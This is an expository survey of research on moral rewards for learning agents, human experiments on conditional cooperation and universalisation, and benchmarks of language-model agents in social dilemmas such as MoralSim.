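In 2023 the computer scientists Elizaveta Tennant, Stephen Hailes and Mirco Musolesi studied pairs of agents that play games with material payoffs but learn from rewards based on moral principles. The agents played repeated versions of the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and the volunteer's dilemma, in which one player must bear a cost for the benefit of both. *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) uses four of the same rewards in a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0. In the table, *m* is the agent's own material payoff and *o* is the other's. The last four columns give the reward for each pair of actions, with the agent's own action first (C for cooperate, D for defect).

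| Type | Reward | C, C | C, D | D, C | D, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | *m* | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Utilitarian | *m* + *o* | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Equality | 1 − \|*m* − *o*\| / (*m* + *o*) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Kindness | 5 for cooperating | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Deontological | −5 for defecting on an agent that cooperated last time | 0 | 0 | −5 or 0 | −5 or 0 |

Equality and kindness stand for virtues, and the deontological reward for a norm of conditional cooperation.

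The formulas show which pairs should cooperate if the agents learn well. In the prisoner's dilemma, utilitarian and kind agents gain by cooperating with anyone, so they cooperate with each other, but a selfish partner can exploit them. An equality agent matches its partner, so it defects against a selfish one. Two equality agents get the same reward from mutual defection as from mutual cooperation. A deontological agent must not defect against a cooperator, but its reward is 0 whatever it does to a defector.

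Moral agents do better in the stag hunt. A kind agent always hunts stag, so a selfish partner does best by hunting stag too. Two utilitarians can still get stuck hunting hare, as Alger's altruists can.

In one version of the volunteer's dilemma, both agents get 5 if anyone volunteers and 1 if nobody does, and each volunteer loses 2. A kind agent always volunteers, so it gets 3 and a selfish partner gets 5. A utilitarian agent lets a willing partner volunteer alone, because one volunteer yields a total of 8 and two yield 6. An equality agent refuses if its partner refuses, so both get 1, even though volunteering would have given it 3 and its partner 5.

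### Mixed populations and the choice of partner

Tennant and colleagues then tested nine populations of 16 learners. Besides the five types above, they included four antisocial types with reversed aims, such as minimising the total payoff or defecting on cooperators. Each population had eight agents of one type and one of every other type. In each of 30,000 episodes, every agent saw the others' last moves, chose a partner and played one round of the prisoner's dilemma.

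Cooperation was highest, at about 70%, in populations where most agents were utilitarian or kind. Selfish agents mostly defected in every population, but they cooperated nearly 40% of the time when surrounded by equality agents, who cooperated at about the same rate. The equality agents' population had the most equal payoffs, but mutual defection produced this equality as often as mutual cooperation did.

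The deontological agents learned almost immediately to cooperate nearly all the time. But a population with a deontological majority reached only 60% cooperation, because these agents chose aggressive partners, who defected on them every time. The deontological agents earned the lowest material payoffs of any type.

The reward formula explains this choice. A deontological agent can never get more than 0, and it loses 5 whenever it defects on an agent that cooperated last time. Every agent in the experiment acted at random 5% of the time, so even one whose policy was always to cooperate would defect about once in 40 rounds. A deontological agent with that policy loses an average of 0.125 per round with a cooperative partner, but nothing with a partner that has just defected. Its best policy is therefore to avoid partners that cooperated last time, and the deontological type often did very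 well by its own moral reward.

Few defenders of conditional cooperation would say they meant this. If the reward were +5 for cooperating with a cooperator, the agents would have a reason to seek cooperators out. The malicious version of the same type supports this, since it earns +5 for defecting on a cooperator and learned to choose deontological and kind partners over selfish ones. A penalty and a bonus can express the same norm when partners are fixed, yet lead agents to choose opposite kinds of partners when they can select them.

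### Caring about payoffs one cannot see

The utilitarian and equality rewards also require an agent to know what the other received. A simulation can easily provide this, but people and machines rarely have direct access to how good an outcome was for someone else. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) let each agent learn a model of its own reward and apply it to what it sees happening to others, so that it estimates what it would have received in their place. The agent can then use these estimates in a moral reward such as inequity aversion, which subtracts one penalty for receiving less than others and another for receiving more.

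They tested this in three games that unfold over many steps. In one, some agents must give up reward to pull a lever so that the others can leave a room. In another, agents must clean a river, without reward, to keep apples growing. In the third, they must leave some apples unpicked so that the supply can recover. In every game, the best learners of this kind produced more in total than ordinary selfish learners. In the first two, they matched agents who could see everyone's true rewards. In the river game, learners with inequity aversion even produced more than those agents and left the worst-off agent with more than twice as much.

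In the main experiments, every agent had the same reward function, so one agent could accurately estimate another's reward. When reward functions differ, the method measures what the observer would want in the other agent's place, a familiar weakness of the golden rule.

Mohamed and colleagues also found that the most productive arrangements often left one agent with almost nothing, because an agent has to pull the lever or clean the river. They therefore selected arrangements by a product-based measure of welfare as well as by the total. When they also gave agents a record of who had been ahead in earlier episodes, the agents shared the work at the lever.

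### Training language models with moral rewards

Researchers have since used the same kind of reward to train language models. The 2023 paper *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment* places such methods between two extremes, hand-coded moral rules and values that a model learns from human feedback without anyone stating them. With a moral reward, designers state the principle explicitly, but the model learns the behaviour through training.

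In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained Gemma2-2b-it, a small open model with about two billion parameters. The prompt showed the payoff table of the prisoner's dilemma and the players' last moves. It called the actions "action1" and "action2", never mentioned cooperation, and asked for the move that would earn the highest score. In training, the reward was the model's own points, both players' combined points, a penalty of 3 for defecting on a player who had just cooperated, or the model's own points minus that penalty. Most of the reported tests used models trained against Tit for Tat.

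Each moral reward produced the intended behaviour. The utilitarian model learned mutual cooperation, and the deontological model almost never defected on a cooperator. Some models first learned to defect during 500 episodes of selfish training. They partly unlearned this over 500 episodes with a moral reward, and in later tests they played much like models trained only on that reward.

A learner can also fail to maximize its own reward. The selfish model learned to defect against Tit for Tat, although defection earns 1 point per round after the first and steady cooperation earns 3. This model's score therefore underestimates what a selfish agent could achieve.

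Tennant and colleagues tested what the models had learned by giving them four other games and new action names. The deontological model continued to follow its norm in all of them. The utilitarian model cooperated almost regardless of the payoffs, even in a game where both players do best by defecting. Its reward had been the total payoff, but always cooperating also maximises the total in the training game, and the model learned this simpler rule.

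The models may have learned something simpler than a commitment to cooperate. When the researchers kept the action names used in training but swapped their meanings, the models' behaviour changed, which suggests that they had partly learned to respond to the names themselves. In the tests with new names, cooperation was still the lower-numbered action, so a habit of choosing that action would look much like a commitment to cooperate. *MoralReason* (2025) objects more broadly that the training and test games are too similar to establish that a moral framework carried over.

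Agents can also be trained without trial and error. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) calculates the best moves in a sequential prisoner's dilemma for a selfish agent and for Alger and Weibull's *homo moralis*, then trains the model GPT-4o to reproduce them. This gives the modeller a precise target, but the moral reasoning takes place in the calculation, before this training begins.

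*Pedagogical Games* offers stronger evidence of transfer. It trained models with moral rewards on numerical games that contained no moral language, then tested them in unrelated interactive environments. The largest reduction in harmful actions was 35%. Training transferred only when it used repeated public goods games of a difficulty suited to the model. Training on two-player games of reciprocity did not transfer, possibly because a rule about the partner's last move is enough for those games, whereas contributing to a group requires something more general. Because the effect carried over to environments with no payoff table, it is harder to explain as a habit of choosing actions with particular names.

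### Changing the rules instead of the agents

A designer can also leave the agents' aims unchanged and look for rules under which they behave well, as Harsanyi did on paper. Nieves Montes and Carles Sierra search for such rules by computer. They represent norms as adjustable numbers, such as the tax rates in a simulated society and the fines for evading taxes. A formula scores how far each outcome promotes a stated value, such as equality, and the program looks for the numbers that give the best average score.

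Choosing the compulsory minimum in the earlier public goods game was a small problem of this kind. A search guided by average payoff would return a minimum of 5 points, but one guided by equality would score every minimum the same, because all players end with equal amounts whatever the minimum is.

This method returns the best norms it has found according to the chosen formula, but its search is heuristic and may miss better ones. The result also depends on the simulation correctly predicting how people behave under each rule. If real taxpayers find a loophole that the simulated ones cannot use, the norms that score best in the model may work poorly in practice.

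Manel Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues aim for a firmer guarantee of ethical behaviour. Their environment gives an agent two rewards, one for its own goal and one for ethical conduct. They calculate how much weight the ethical reward needs so that every policy that maximises the weighted sum is fully ethical. An agent that learns to maximise this sum will therefore behave ethically and pursue its own goal as far as ethics allows.

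In the soldiers' dilemma, suppose the ethical reward is −1 for fleeing and 0 for staying. Fleeing always gains a soldier 1 point, so any weight above 1 on the ethical reward makes him stay. More generally, a sufficient weight exists in any finite environment because there are only finitely many policies to compare. Let *G* be the most an agent could gain for itself by being unethical, and let *d* be the smallest amount by which an unethical policy falls short on the ethical reward. Any weight above *G*/*d* then gives every unethical policy a lower total reward than an ethical one.

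The proof assumes that a fully ethical policy exists, that the designer knows the environment well enough to calculate the weight, and that the agent learns an optimal policy. With several agents, a large weight can make ethical conduct an equilibrium without making it the only one, unless each agent's duty is the same whatever the others do. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues tested the multi-agent case in an apple-gathering game, where agents learned to make up for inequalities between them by giving.

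The proof also assumes that the ethical reward is correct. If the designers had used the deontological penalty from the mixed populations and let agents choose their partners, giving that penalty more weight would only have strengthened the agents' preference for partnering with defectors.

### A simulated foraging society

A language model can also play a moral type without being trained to, because a prompt can describe the type. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026) simulated a society of prehistoric hunter-gatherers this way in *An LLM-based Agent Simulation Approach to Study Moral Evolution*. Universal agents help everyone and harm nobody. Reciprocal agents help those who treat others the same way. Kin-focused agents help only relatives, and selfish agents help nobody, including their own children.

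Each run began with two agents of each type. Agents could gather plants, hunt alone or together, share food, talk, rob, fight and reproduce. They died if their health ran out or they grew too old, and children inherited their parents' type. The researchers ran the simulation 20 times in four settings and recorded which types still had living members at step 80.

| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
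|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful food, visible types | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to talk | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Hidden types | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that universal and reciprocal morality were the most stable and that selection strongly disfavoured selfishness. The claim about stability fits the universal agents best, since they survived in at least half the runs of every setting. Reciprocal agents did no better than selfish ones when food was plentiful. Kin-focused agents did best in that setting but died out in every run with scarce food or less time to talk. With four runs per setting, a difference between two survivals and three could easily be chance. The researchers repeated the first setting with two other language models, and kin-focused agents again did best, but they reported no such check for the other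 three settings.

The prompts determine how individual agents behave. Each prompt describes the agent's moral type, and the agent checks whether its plan is faithful to that type before acting. The researchers wanted this consistency, and a second model could identify an agent's type from its behaviour 89% of the time. Citing the universal agents' generosity as a finding would therefore be a mistake.

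The prompts don't state which type will survive, or how. When types were hidden, reciprocal agents sometimes mistook a cooperator for a selfish agent and lost an ally. Universal agents avoided this loss because they did not need to judge other agents. When food was scarce, selfish agents attacked each other first, since each saw the others as rivals. Both patterns emerged from the interaction, though a language model described as selfish in its prompt may partly be reproducing how selfish characters behave in its training text.

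The selfish type also started with a handicap. Newborns have very little health and usually need food from a parent, but the researchers defined selfish agents as wanting children and never feeding them, because a selfish agent that fed its children would be hard to distinguish from a kin-focused one. The decline of selfish families is therefore partly a result of combining this definition with a world where newborns need feeding. In the model of Avataneo and colleagues, by contrast, and in most of the proofs about selection, a selfish agent's offspring do as well as its payoffs allow.

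### Moral calculations that take too long

A principle may also be impossible to follow because the calculation it requires is too long. In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, Stenseke (2023) examines consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics using complexity theory, which measures how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with its size. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size, such as its square or cube. If the number of steps doubles with every added item, the problem soon becomes too large for any computer to solve in a practical amount of time.

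Stenseke's introductory example is a salad bar, but choosing aid projects has the same structure. Suppose a relief agency could fund any of 30 projects. If their benefits simply add up, it can look at each project once and fund those that do more good than harm. But projects interact. Free food and support for local farmers may both do good alone, while together the free food ruins the farmers. To be sure of the best result, the agency must compare every combination, and 30 projects have 1,073,741,823 of them. At one per second, this takes 34 years. A computer that checked a billion combinations per second would need 13 days for 50 projects and about 37 years for 60. (Stenseke gives 37 billion years for 60, which is the figure for one combination per second.)

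Consequentialist choice is also difficult because an agent must infer causes from uncertain evidence, plan in a changing world that it sees only in part, and predict others who are predicting it. Stenseke finds that most of the problems posed by all three traditions become intractable in some cases, especially if the agent must satisfy the ideal perfectly, and concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible.

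An agent that follows the rule "do not defect on someone who has just cooperated" needs to remember only the other player's last move, whereas one that maximises the total payoff needs to know or estimate what everyone receives. Tennant and colleagues consider the norm's lower information requirement a practical advantage. Universal agents in the foraging society benefited similarly from a rule that did not require them to judge anyone's character.

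Deontology has a computational advantage only when its rules are short and specific. Stenseke finds that applying general rules, reasoning logically about duties and interpreting moral terms can all be intractable, and that some problems of this kind are undecidable, meaning no program can solve every case. Istrate proved that the "what if everyone did that?" test can also be very hard to compute for mixed Kantian equilibria.

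Someone must also choose the rules. A society that picks its code from 30 possible prohibitions whose effects interact faces as many combinations as the relief agency. It can do this work in advance and reuse the answer, but it will probably have to settle for a good code instead of the best one. A utilitarian can accept all of this by treating the principle of utility as the standard for which acts are right and using simpler rules to decide what to do. Complexity results then count against utilitarianism as a way to make decisions, but not as a standard. These results also concern worst cases and exact answers, so approximations may still work well in most cases.

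### The principle and its encoding

An agent's learned behaviour depends on its principle, the formula that encodes that principle, the learning method and the other agents it learned with. An observer can't tell from the behaviour alone which of these produced it. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019), purely selfish learners who could choose their partners learned to play Tit for Tat, while those matched at random learned to always defect. Tit for Tat never defects on a player who has just cooperated, so these selfish agents would fully satisfy the deontological norm against doing so.

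*Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2025) treats a virtue as a stable habit and proposes changing an agent's partners or incentives after training to see whether its conduct lasts. This test could identify the selfish Tit for Tat players, who would have reason to start defecting once they could no longer choose their partners. But persistence isn't enough for virtue. The utilitarian language model had a very stable habit of cooperating, and kept cooperating in a game where this made both players worse off.

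*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) found that training can make a language model more consistent without improving its moral judgement. The researchers took dilemmas from novels, used a logic program to confirm that the duties in each one conflicted, and rewarded the model for arguments that it rated as good.

Whether a failure counts against a moral principle depends on whether it would persist if the principle were encoded differently. The deontological agents preferred partners who defect because their norm was encoded as a penalty. A bonus would have expressed the norm equally well, so this preference is weak evidence against conditional cooperation. The exploitation of kind agents would persist, because any faithful encoding of "cooperate with everyone" makes an agent cooperate with defectors, and in a prisoner's dilemma a selfish partner will profit from that. This is a real drawback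 of the principle, though one already known to people who think kindness is owed even to those who abuse it.

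## Experiments with people

Modellers choose whether the agents in these models are selfish, utilitarian or universalising. To find out which types exist among people, experimenters watch what people do with real money or ask them what they think is right.

### Conditional cooperators and free riders

A single contribution to a common pot is weak evidence of the contributor's type, because someone who gives 10 tokens may be an altruist or may give them only because they expect everyone else to give 10. In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) distinguished these motives by asking 44 students in Zurich how their contributions would depend on other people's.

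The students played a public goods game in groups of four, with 20 tokens each. Every token in the pot paid 0.4 to each member, so contributing a token cost the giver 0.6 and brought the other three a total of 1.2. Each student first named an amount to contribute, then filled in a table with the amount they would give if the others gave an average of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 20. Finally, a die roll picked one member of each group. That member's contribution came from their table, based on the amounts the other three had named. Any entry could therefore cost real money, and since the students played only once, nobody could gain by building a reputation.

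| Pattern in the table | Students |
|---|---|
| Gives more when the others give more | 22 |
| Gives nothing in any case | 13 |
| Gives more until the others average about 10, then less | 6 |
| Other | 3 |

Half the students were conditional cooperators and about 30% were free riders. Only four students exactly matched the others' average contribution. Conditional cooperators usually gave somewhat less than that average, and only 12% of their entries were above it.

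Several of the modelled types do not fit these results. In this game, a utilitarian gives all 20 tokens whatever the others do, but none of the 44 students did this. *Homo moralis* also ignores what the others do, giving everything if κ is above one half and nothing if it is below. *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* makes the same objection to theories based on altruism or on the pleasure of giving. The conditional cooperators look more like equality agents, maximin agents or Gauthier's constrained maximisers.

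Their behaviour could also explain why contributions usually fall when a group plays repeatedly. Suppose three people each give 10 tokens in the first round and then match the average that the other members gave in the previous round, while a fourth always gives nothing. The three each give 6.7 tokens in the second round, 4.4 in the third and 3.0 in the fourth. If they give slightly less than the average, as most of the students did, contributions fall faster.

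Cooperation can last longer when people know who is contributing. In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), groups of five people played the river game, in which players must stop collecting apples to clean the river. Groups succeeded, mostly by taking turns, when players could recognise each other and track who had cleaned, but failed when players were anonymous. Learning agents showed the same difference when they received an extra reward for keeping up their reputation, though Hughes and colleagues accept that another motive might also explain the human results.

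### Estimating fairness and universalising together

People may have several moral concerns at once. To measure them, van Leeuwen and Alger (2023) had 136 people at Tilburg University play 18 two-person games for money (*Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*). Six were prisoner's dilemmas in which one player moved first, six were trust games and six were ultimatum games, in which one player can propose an unequal split and the other can reject it at a cost to both. Participants had an equal chance of playing either role, so they said what they would do in both. They also predicted what others would do, and could earn money for accuracy.

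The model starts with a person's own payoff. It subtracts one penalty for being behind the other player and another for being ahead, and gives weight κ to what the person would get if the other player used the same strategy too. An altruist dislikes being ahead but doesn't mind being behind, because the other player gains.

One of the trust games shows how choices can distinguish universalising from the other concerns. If the first player doesn't invest, both get 30. If she invests, the second player either shares, so that both get the same amount, or keeps 90 and leaves her with 10. Suppose the first player would share if she moved second, but expects her partner to keep the money. If she cares only about actual results, the amount that sharing pays can't affect whether she invests, because she expects no sharing. That amount does matter if she universalises, because she then imagines a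 partner who acts as she would. If she doesn't mind getting less than her partner, she invests once κ reaches 1/3 when sharing pays 50 each, or 0.2 when it pays 70 each.

Van Leeuwen and Alger left out 24 people whose choices produced extreme estimates. Their model with three types describes the other 112 as follows.

| Type | Share | Weight on being behind | Weight on being ahead | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
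| Dislikes both | 48% | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| Dislikes being ahead | 17% | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| Dislikes being behind | 36% | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.09 |

All three types universalise a little, and none is purely selfish. But a κ of about 0.1 is too small to change many decisions and far below the 0.5 needed for cooperation in the soldiers' dilemma. People who disliked being behind but not being ahead defected at every opportunity in about 84% of the dilemmas. They would also enter only zeros in the Zurich table, so some of the 13 free riders there may have cared about fairness, but only when they were losing out.

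To test the models, van Leeuwen and Alger estimated each person's weights from 17 games and predicted that person's choices in the remaining one.

| What the model includes | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random choice) | 20.8% |
| Self-interest | 48.8% |
| Self-interest, being behind or ahead | 55.2% |
| The same, plus universalising | 55.5% |
| The same, plus reciprocity | 59.1% |
| The same, plus both | 58.8% |

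Reciprocity here means that a person's concern about being ahead or behind depends on how the other player has behaved. Reciprocity adds about four percentage points, compared with 0.3 for universalising. Another comparison, that penalises extra parameters, favours including universalising for 21 of the 112 people and a dislike of being ahead for 77.

These results assume that people don't mind risk. Someone who offers an equal split in an ultimatum game may dislike being ahead, or may want to avoid the risk of rejection. When van Leeuwen and Alger assume a common form of risk aversion, the average κ doubles to 0.20 and the average dislike of being ahead disappears. Including universalising then substantially improves predictions in the models with one or two types. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that people universalise, but how much depends on an assumption about their attitude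 to risk.

*The Many Faces of Human Sociality* (Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk, 2019) provides better evidence that a few types can describe most people. It also found three types, and people's types were stable over time. A person's type predicted their choices in further games almost as well as a separate estimate for that person.

### What if everyone felt free to do that?

People may universalise more when they judge actions than when they choose them. *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020) studied problems in which an action is harmless if a few people do it and disastrous if many do. In the main story, 20 holidaymakers fish in a lake, and a new hook would let each catch many more fish. Nothing bad happens if fewer than three people use the hook, but the fish die out if more than seven do. John wants to use it and knows that nobody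 else will.

In one version, the other fishers have no interest in the hook, and 76% of participants said John could use it. In the other version, they would all like to use it but hold back to protect the fish, and only 44% said he could. John's action has the same effect in both versions, so its actual consequences cannot explain the difference. In a second experiment, everyone else wanted the hook but refused it out of commitment to traditional fishing. When widespread use would have killed off the fish, 51% of participants accepted John's use of the hook, compared with 93% when it would not have. Participants were therefore not simply copying the other fishers' disapproval.

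Levine and colleagues think that people imagine everyone feeling *free* to do something, rather than everyone doing it. Otherwise it would be wrong to become a dentist, because society would collapse if everybody did. In their model, *n* is the number of people who would use the hook if they felt free to, and *U*(*n*) is how well things would go if they all did. The probability that someone finds John's action acceptable is

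1 / (1 + e^(*s*(*U*(0) − *U*(*n*)) + *b*))

where *s* measures how strongly the imagined result affects the judgement, and *b* is a general tendency to condemn. If enough people want the hook to kill off the fish, *U*(*n*) is far below *U*(0) and the probability falls.

To test this, the researchers varied both the number of interested people and the number of hooks the lake could bear. John's action was always accepted by 55% of participants and always condemned by 18%. Among the other 27%, acceptance fell most sharply where the model predicted, and the same values of *s* and *b* fitted both kinds of lake. However, the researchers fitted the model only to this 27%, after excluding half of the original 700 participants for failing control questions. Most people's answers did not depend on how many others were interested, so the fit shows only how some people judge such cases.

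A further experiment tested whose welfare people consider when they judge an act. John now runs a tour boat, and a new motor oil would raise his profits. If the fishers all used it too, the fish would die out, but John's business would not suffer. Seventy-one percent of participants found his use of the oil acceptable when the fishers had no interest in it, compared with 42% when the fishers were interested. A universaliser who asks only "what would I get if everyone did that?" would accept it in both cases. Kant's test would also permit it, on the reading in which an act is wrong if universal adoption would defeat its purpose. The participants judged more like Harsanyi's rule utilitarians, who consider everyone's welfare.

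The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg argued that people learn to universalise only as adults, and usually only through philosophical training. Levine and colleagues told children aged 4 to 11 about Jimmy, who wants to take a stone from a path for his collection. The children were more likely to approve of his taking it if no other child wanted a stone, and this difference did not depend on age. But the effect was small. Of the 180 children who judged two stories, 143 gave the same answer to both, 26 changed their answer in the predicted direction and 11 changed it in the opposite direction.

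### What the parties would have agreed to

Another way to judge an act is to ask whether the people it affects would have agreed to it if they could have negotiated. Psychologists call this virtual bargaining. It resembles the bargaining theories of Nash and Gauthier, except that one person imagines the negotiation. People may often skip the offers and counteroffers and go straight to a likely result, such as an equal split.

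Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *When rules are over-ruled*, used this idea to study when people think breaking a rule is acceptable. In one story, a stranger offers a man a large sum, such as a million dollars, to paint his neighbour's house blue while the neighbour is away and can't be asked. Le Pargneux (2025), in the review *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, reports that many participants thought the man could accept if the sum was large enough to compensate the neighbour. They were more willing to allow it if the neighbour was a reasonable person who would probably have agreed. They also thought the man should pay the neighbour rather than give the money to charity, although a utilitarian might well prefer the charity.

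*Resource-Rational Virtual Bargaining for Moral Judgment* (Trujillo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a formal model of when people make moral judgments by imagining a negotiation and when they follow a simple rule. Imagining a negotiation takes effort, so the model predicts that people will do it when the stakes are high and follow the rule when the stakes are low. According to Le Pargneux, about a third of participants switched between the two methods in this way. Another third always imagined a negotiation, and the rest always followed the rule.

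*A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme, 2026) models virtual bargaining as a formal debate, in which each person's reasons for or against an act are arguments that can defeat one another. Every reason must concern one person and one value, such as privacy, and it counts only if the act promotes or violates that value strongly enough for that person. A strong reason can outweigh a weaker one, but reasons cannot be added together, so ten people's mild inconvenience cannot outweigh one person's serious objection, although it could in a utilitarian sum. The model is designed for household robots and similar machines, and the paper illustrates it with an example but does not test it on people.

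### Seven kinds of cooperation in 60 societies

Most of these experiments used students or online volunteers, so their results may not hold elsewhere. The theory of morality as cooperation, however, is a claim about all societies. Le Pargneux explains that it uses game theory to identify recurring problems of cooperation in social life and derives the different parts of morality from them.

In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse tested the theory's prediction that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting prior possession. The last is the rule that prevented fights in hawk-dove. The researchers searched anthropologists' accounts of 60 societies for passages about these behaviours,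 and coded whether the people in each account considered them good or bad. The behaviour counted as good in 961 of 962 cases, and most of the seven appeared in most of the societies.

This is strong evidence that people widely approve of cooperation, but weaker evidence that morality consists of it. The researchers looked only for the seven behaviours, so they could not have found moral rules unrelated to cooperation, which may include some food taboos. Knowing that people approve of a behaviour also doesn't show how they weigh it against others. Two societies could both value family and fairness, yet disagree about whether an official may give a cousin a job.

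### Moral judgements and paid choices

People who judge John's fishing hook lose nothing by condemning him. In the paid games, cooperating costs money, and even the conditional cooperators in Zurich tended to give less than the others did. But the two kinds of experiment also used different games and different definitions of universalising, since van Leeuwen and Alger's κ applies to a person's own payoff. The results therefore don't establish that people universalise when they judge but not when they have to pay. A fair comparison would have the same people judge a fishing problem and then play it for money.

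Le Pargneux, Nick Chater and Hossam Zeitoun ran a similar experiment on virtual bargaining. Players could destroy another player's lottery ticket without permission, which released extra tickets. Most thought it best to destroy the ticket and share the extra ones with its owner, rather than leave the ticket alone, keep all the extra tickets, or give a third player tickets worth even more. Many also chose to share when real prizes were at stake, so this kind of judgement does not always disappear when people have something to lose.

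Data on people's choices can change which principle does best in a model. If an agent moves first in the soldiers' dilemma and its partners are conditional cooperators and free riders in the Zurich proportions of 22 to 13, it averages about 1.26 by always cooperating and gets 1 by always defecting. If every partner were a free rider, it would get 0 by cooperating and still get 1 by defecting. A modeller who tests moral principles only against selfish opponents may therefore underestimate how well unconditional cooperation does among people.

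But a common moral judgement can be mistaken. Le Pargneux and Fiery Cushman asked people about pairs who would both benefit if one of them did something unpleasant, such as colleagues sharing a taxi who must decide whom to drop off first. Le Pargneux reports that in five experiments, participants' judgements favoured whoever had more bargaining power. A realistic model of human morality should probably include this tendency. Yet Luke, who gets 17 of 43 evenings because Matthew can better bear the noise, could accept these findings and still reasonably call the division unfair.

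## Tests of language-model agents in social dilemmas

Researchers also test language models in the kinds of games used in experiments with people. A program describes the situation in words, reads the model's chosen action from its reply, and reports the result before the next round. Most of the models tested had neither the moral rewards that Tennant and colleagues used in training nor the moral types that Zhou and colleagues wrote into their foraging agents' prompts. Their behavior came from ordinary training and depended heavily on how the researchers described the game.

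### Four ways to score conduct

The most common measure is the cooperation rate, the share of rounds in which an agent cooperates or the share of its points that it contributes. Researchers also measure what the agent earns, whether it or a shared resource survives, and how closely its actions or reasoning agree with a stated norm.

A payoff score needs a point of comparison, and the choice can reverse a ranking. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) compares an agent's payoff with the best and worst it could have received, given what the other agent did. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets the payoff when everyone defects to 0 and the payoff when everyone cooperates to 1. The soldiers' dilemma illustrates how the two scores differ.

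| Own action, other's action | Payoff | Backmann and colleagues' score | Tewolde and colleagues' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 2 | 0% | 1 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0 | 0% | −1 |
| Defect, cooperate | 3 | 100% | 2 |
| Defect, defect | 1 | 100% | 0 |

On the first scale, two soldiers who both stay get the lowest possible score and two who both flee get the highest, although they earn more when both stay. In both of Backmann and colleagues' games, the payoff score equals, by formula, 100% minus the cooperation rate, and their figures for every model are within two points of this. The payoff score therefore adds almost no information beyond the cooperation rate. It measures what an agent gives up by cooperating but doesn't count what the pair gains.

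Survival can also mean two things. In a simulated fishery, it usually means how long the fish last. Backmann and colleagues instead measure how often an agent keeps its own payoff above a threshold in rounds where some choice would push it below. Restraint tends to raise the first kind of survival and lower the second.

*MOREBENCH* (2025) measures a model's agreement with a norm by scoring its reasoning. For 1,000 dilemmas, experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria, such as whether the reasoning identifies a particular person's interests, and another model checks which criteria the reasoning meets. A further 150 cases prompt the model to reason within a given moral theory. Fourteen models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, averaged 65.9% for Kantian deontology, 64.8% for act utilitarianism, 58.0% for virtue ethics and 56.7% for Gauthier's theory of morality as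 rational bargaining. Qwen3-235B scored highest for both virtue ethics and Gauthier's theory. An earlier version of the same model ranked last for moral conduct in Backmann and colleagues' games, so skill at reasoning within a moral theory is weak evidence that a model will act morally when doing so lowers its payoff.

### Moral settings for the same games

In 2024, Giorgio Piatti and colleagues simulated groups of language-model agents that fished in a shared lake. Most of the models overfished until the stock collapsed. The fish lasted longer when the researchers prompted agents to universalise by telling them that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. This prompt also gave the agents the sustainable catch, which they would otherwise have had to calculate, so the improvement may be due as much to that information as to moral reasoning.

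In 2025, Backmann and colleagues adapted the fishery software to create MoralSim, a test in which doing the right thing costs the agent money. Nine models played repeated two-player prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games, in a neutral version and in three moral settings. In one, business partners have signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully. In another, competing AI companies can respect or violate their users' privacy. In the third, manufacturers choose between a safe and a polluting way to make a household cleaner.

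In the privacy dilemma, if 100 new users are choosing between the two companies, each company gets 50 when both respect privacy. If only one violates privacy, it gets 75 and the other gets 25. If both violate it, watchdogs notice, the market shrinks to 60 users, and each company gets 30. The prompt gave agents no goal. Their opponent either always cooperated or always defected, and in half of the configurations the game ended early if the agent earned too little.

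| Model | Cooperation, neutral version | Cooperation, moral settings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 68.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% | 55.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 48.7% |
| o3-mini | 20.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.8% | 30.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.6% | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.0% | 7.9% |

The moral settings raised every model's cooperation rate, but by very different amounts, and no model cooperated consistently. All nine models cooperated less when their survival was at risk. They also cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma than in the public goods game, partly because the latter allows partial contributions.

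Most models cooperated most in the contract setting and least in the privacy setting. This order is worrying because breaking the contract harms only the business partner, while misconduct in the other two settings harms outsiders. Backmann and colleagues suggest that the relationship between the agents may explain the order, since they are partners in the contract setting and competitors in the others.

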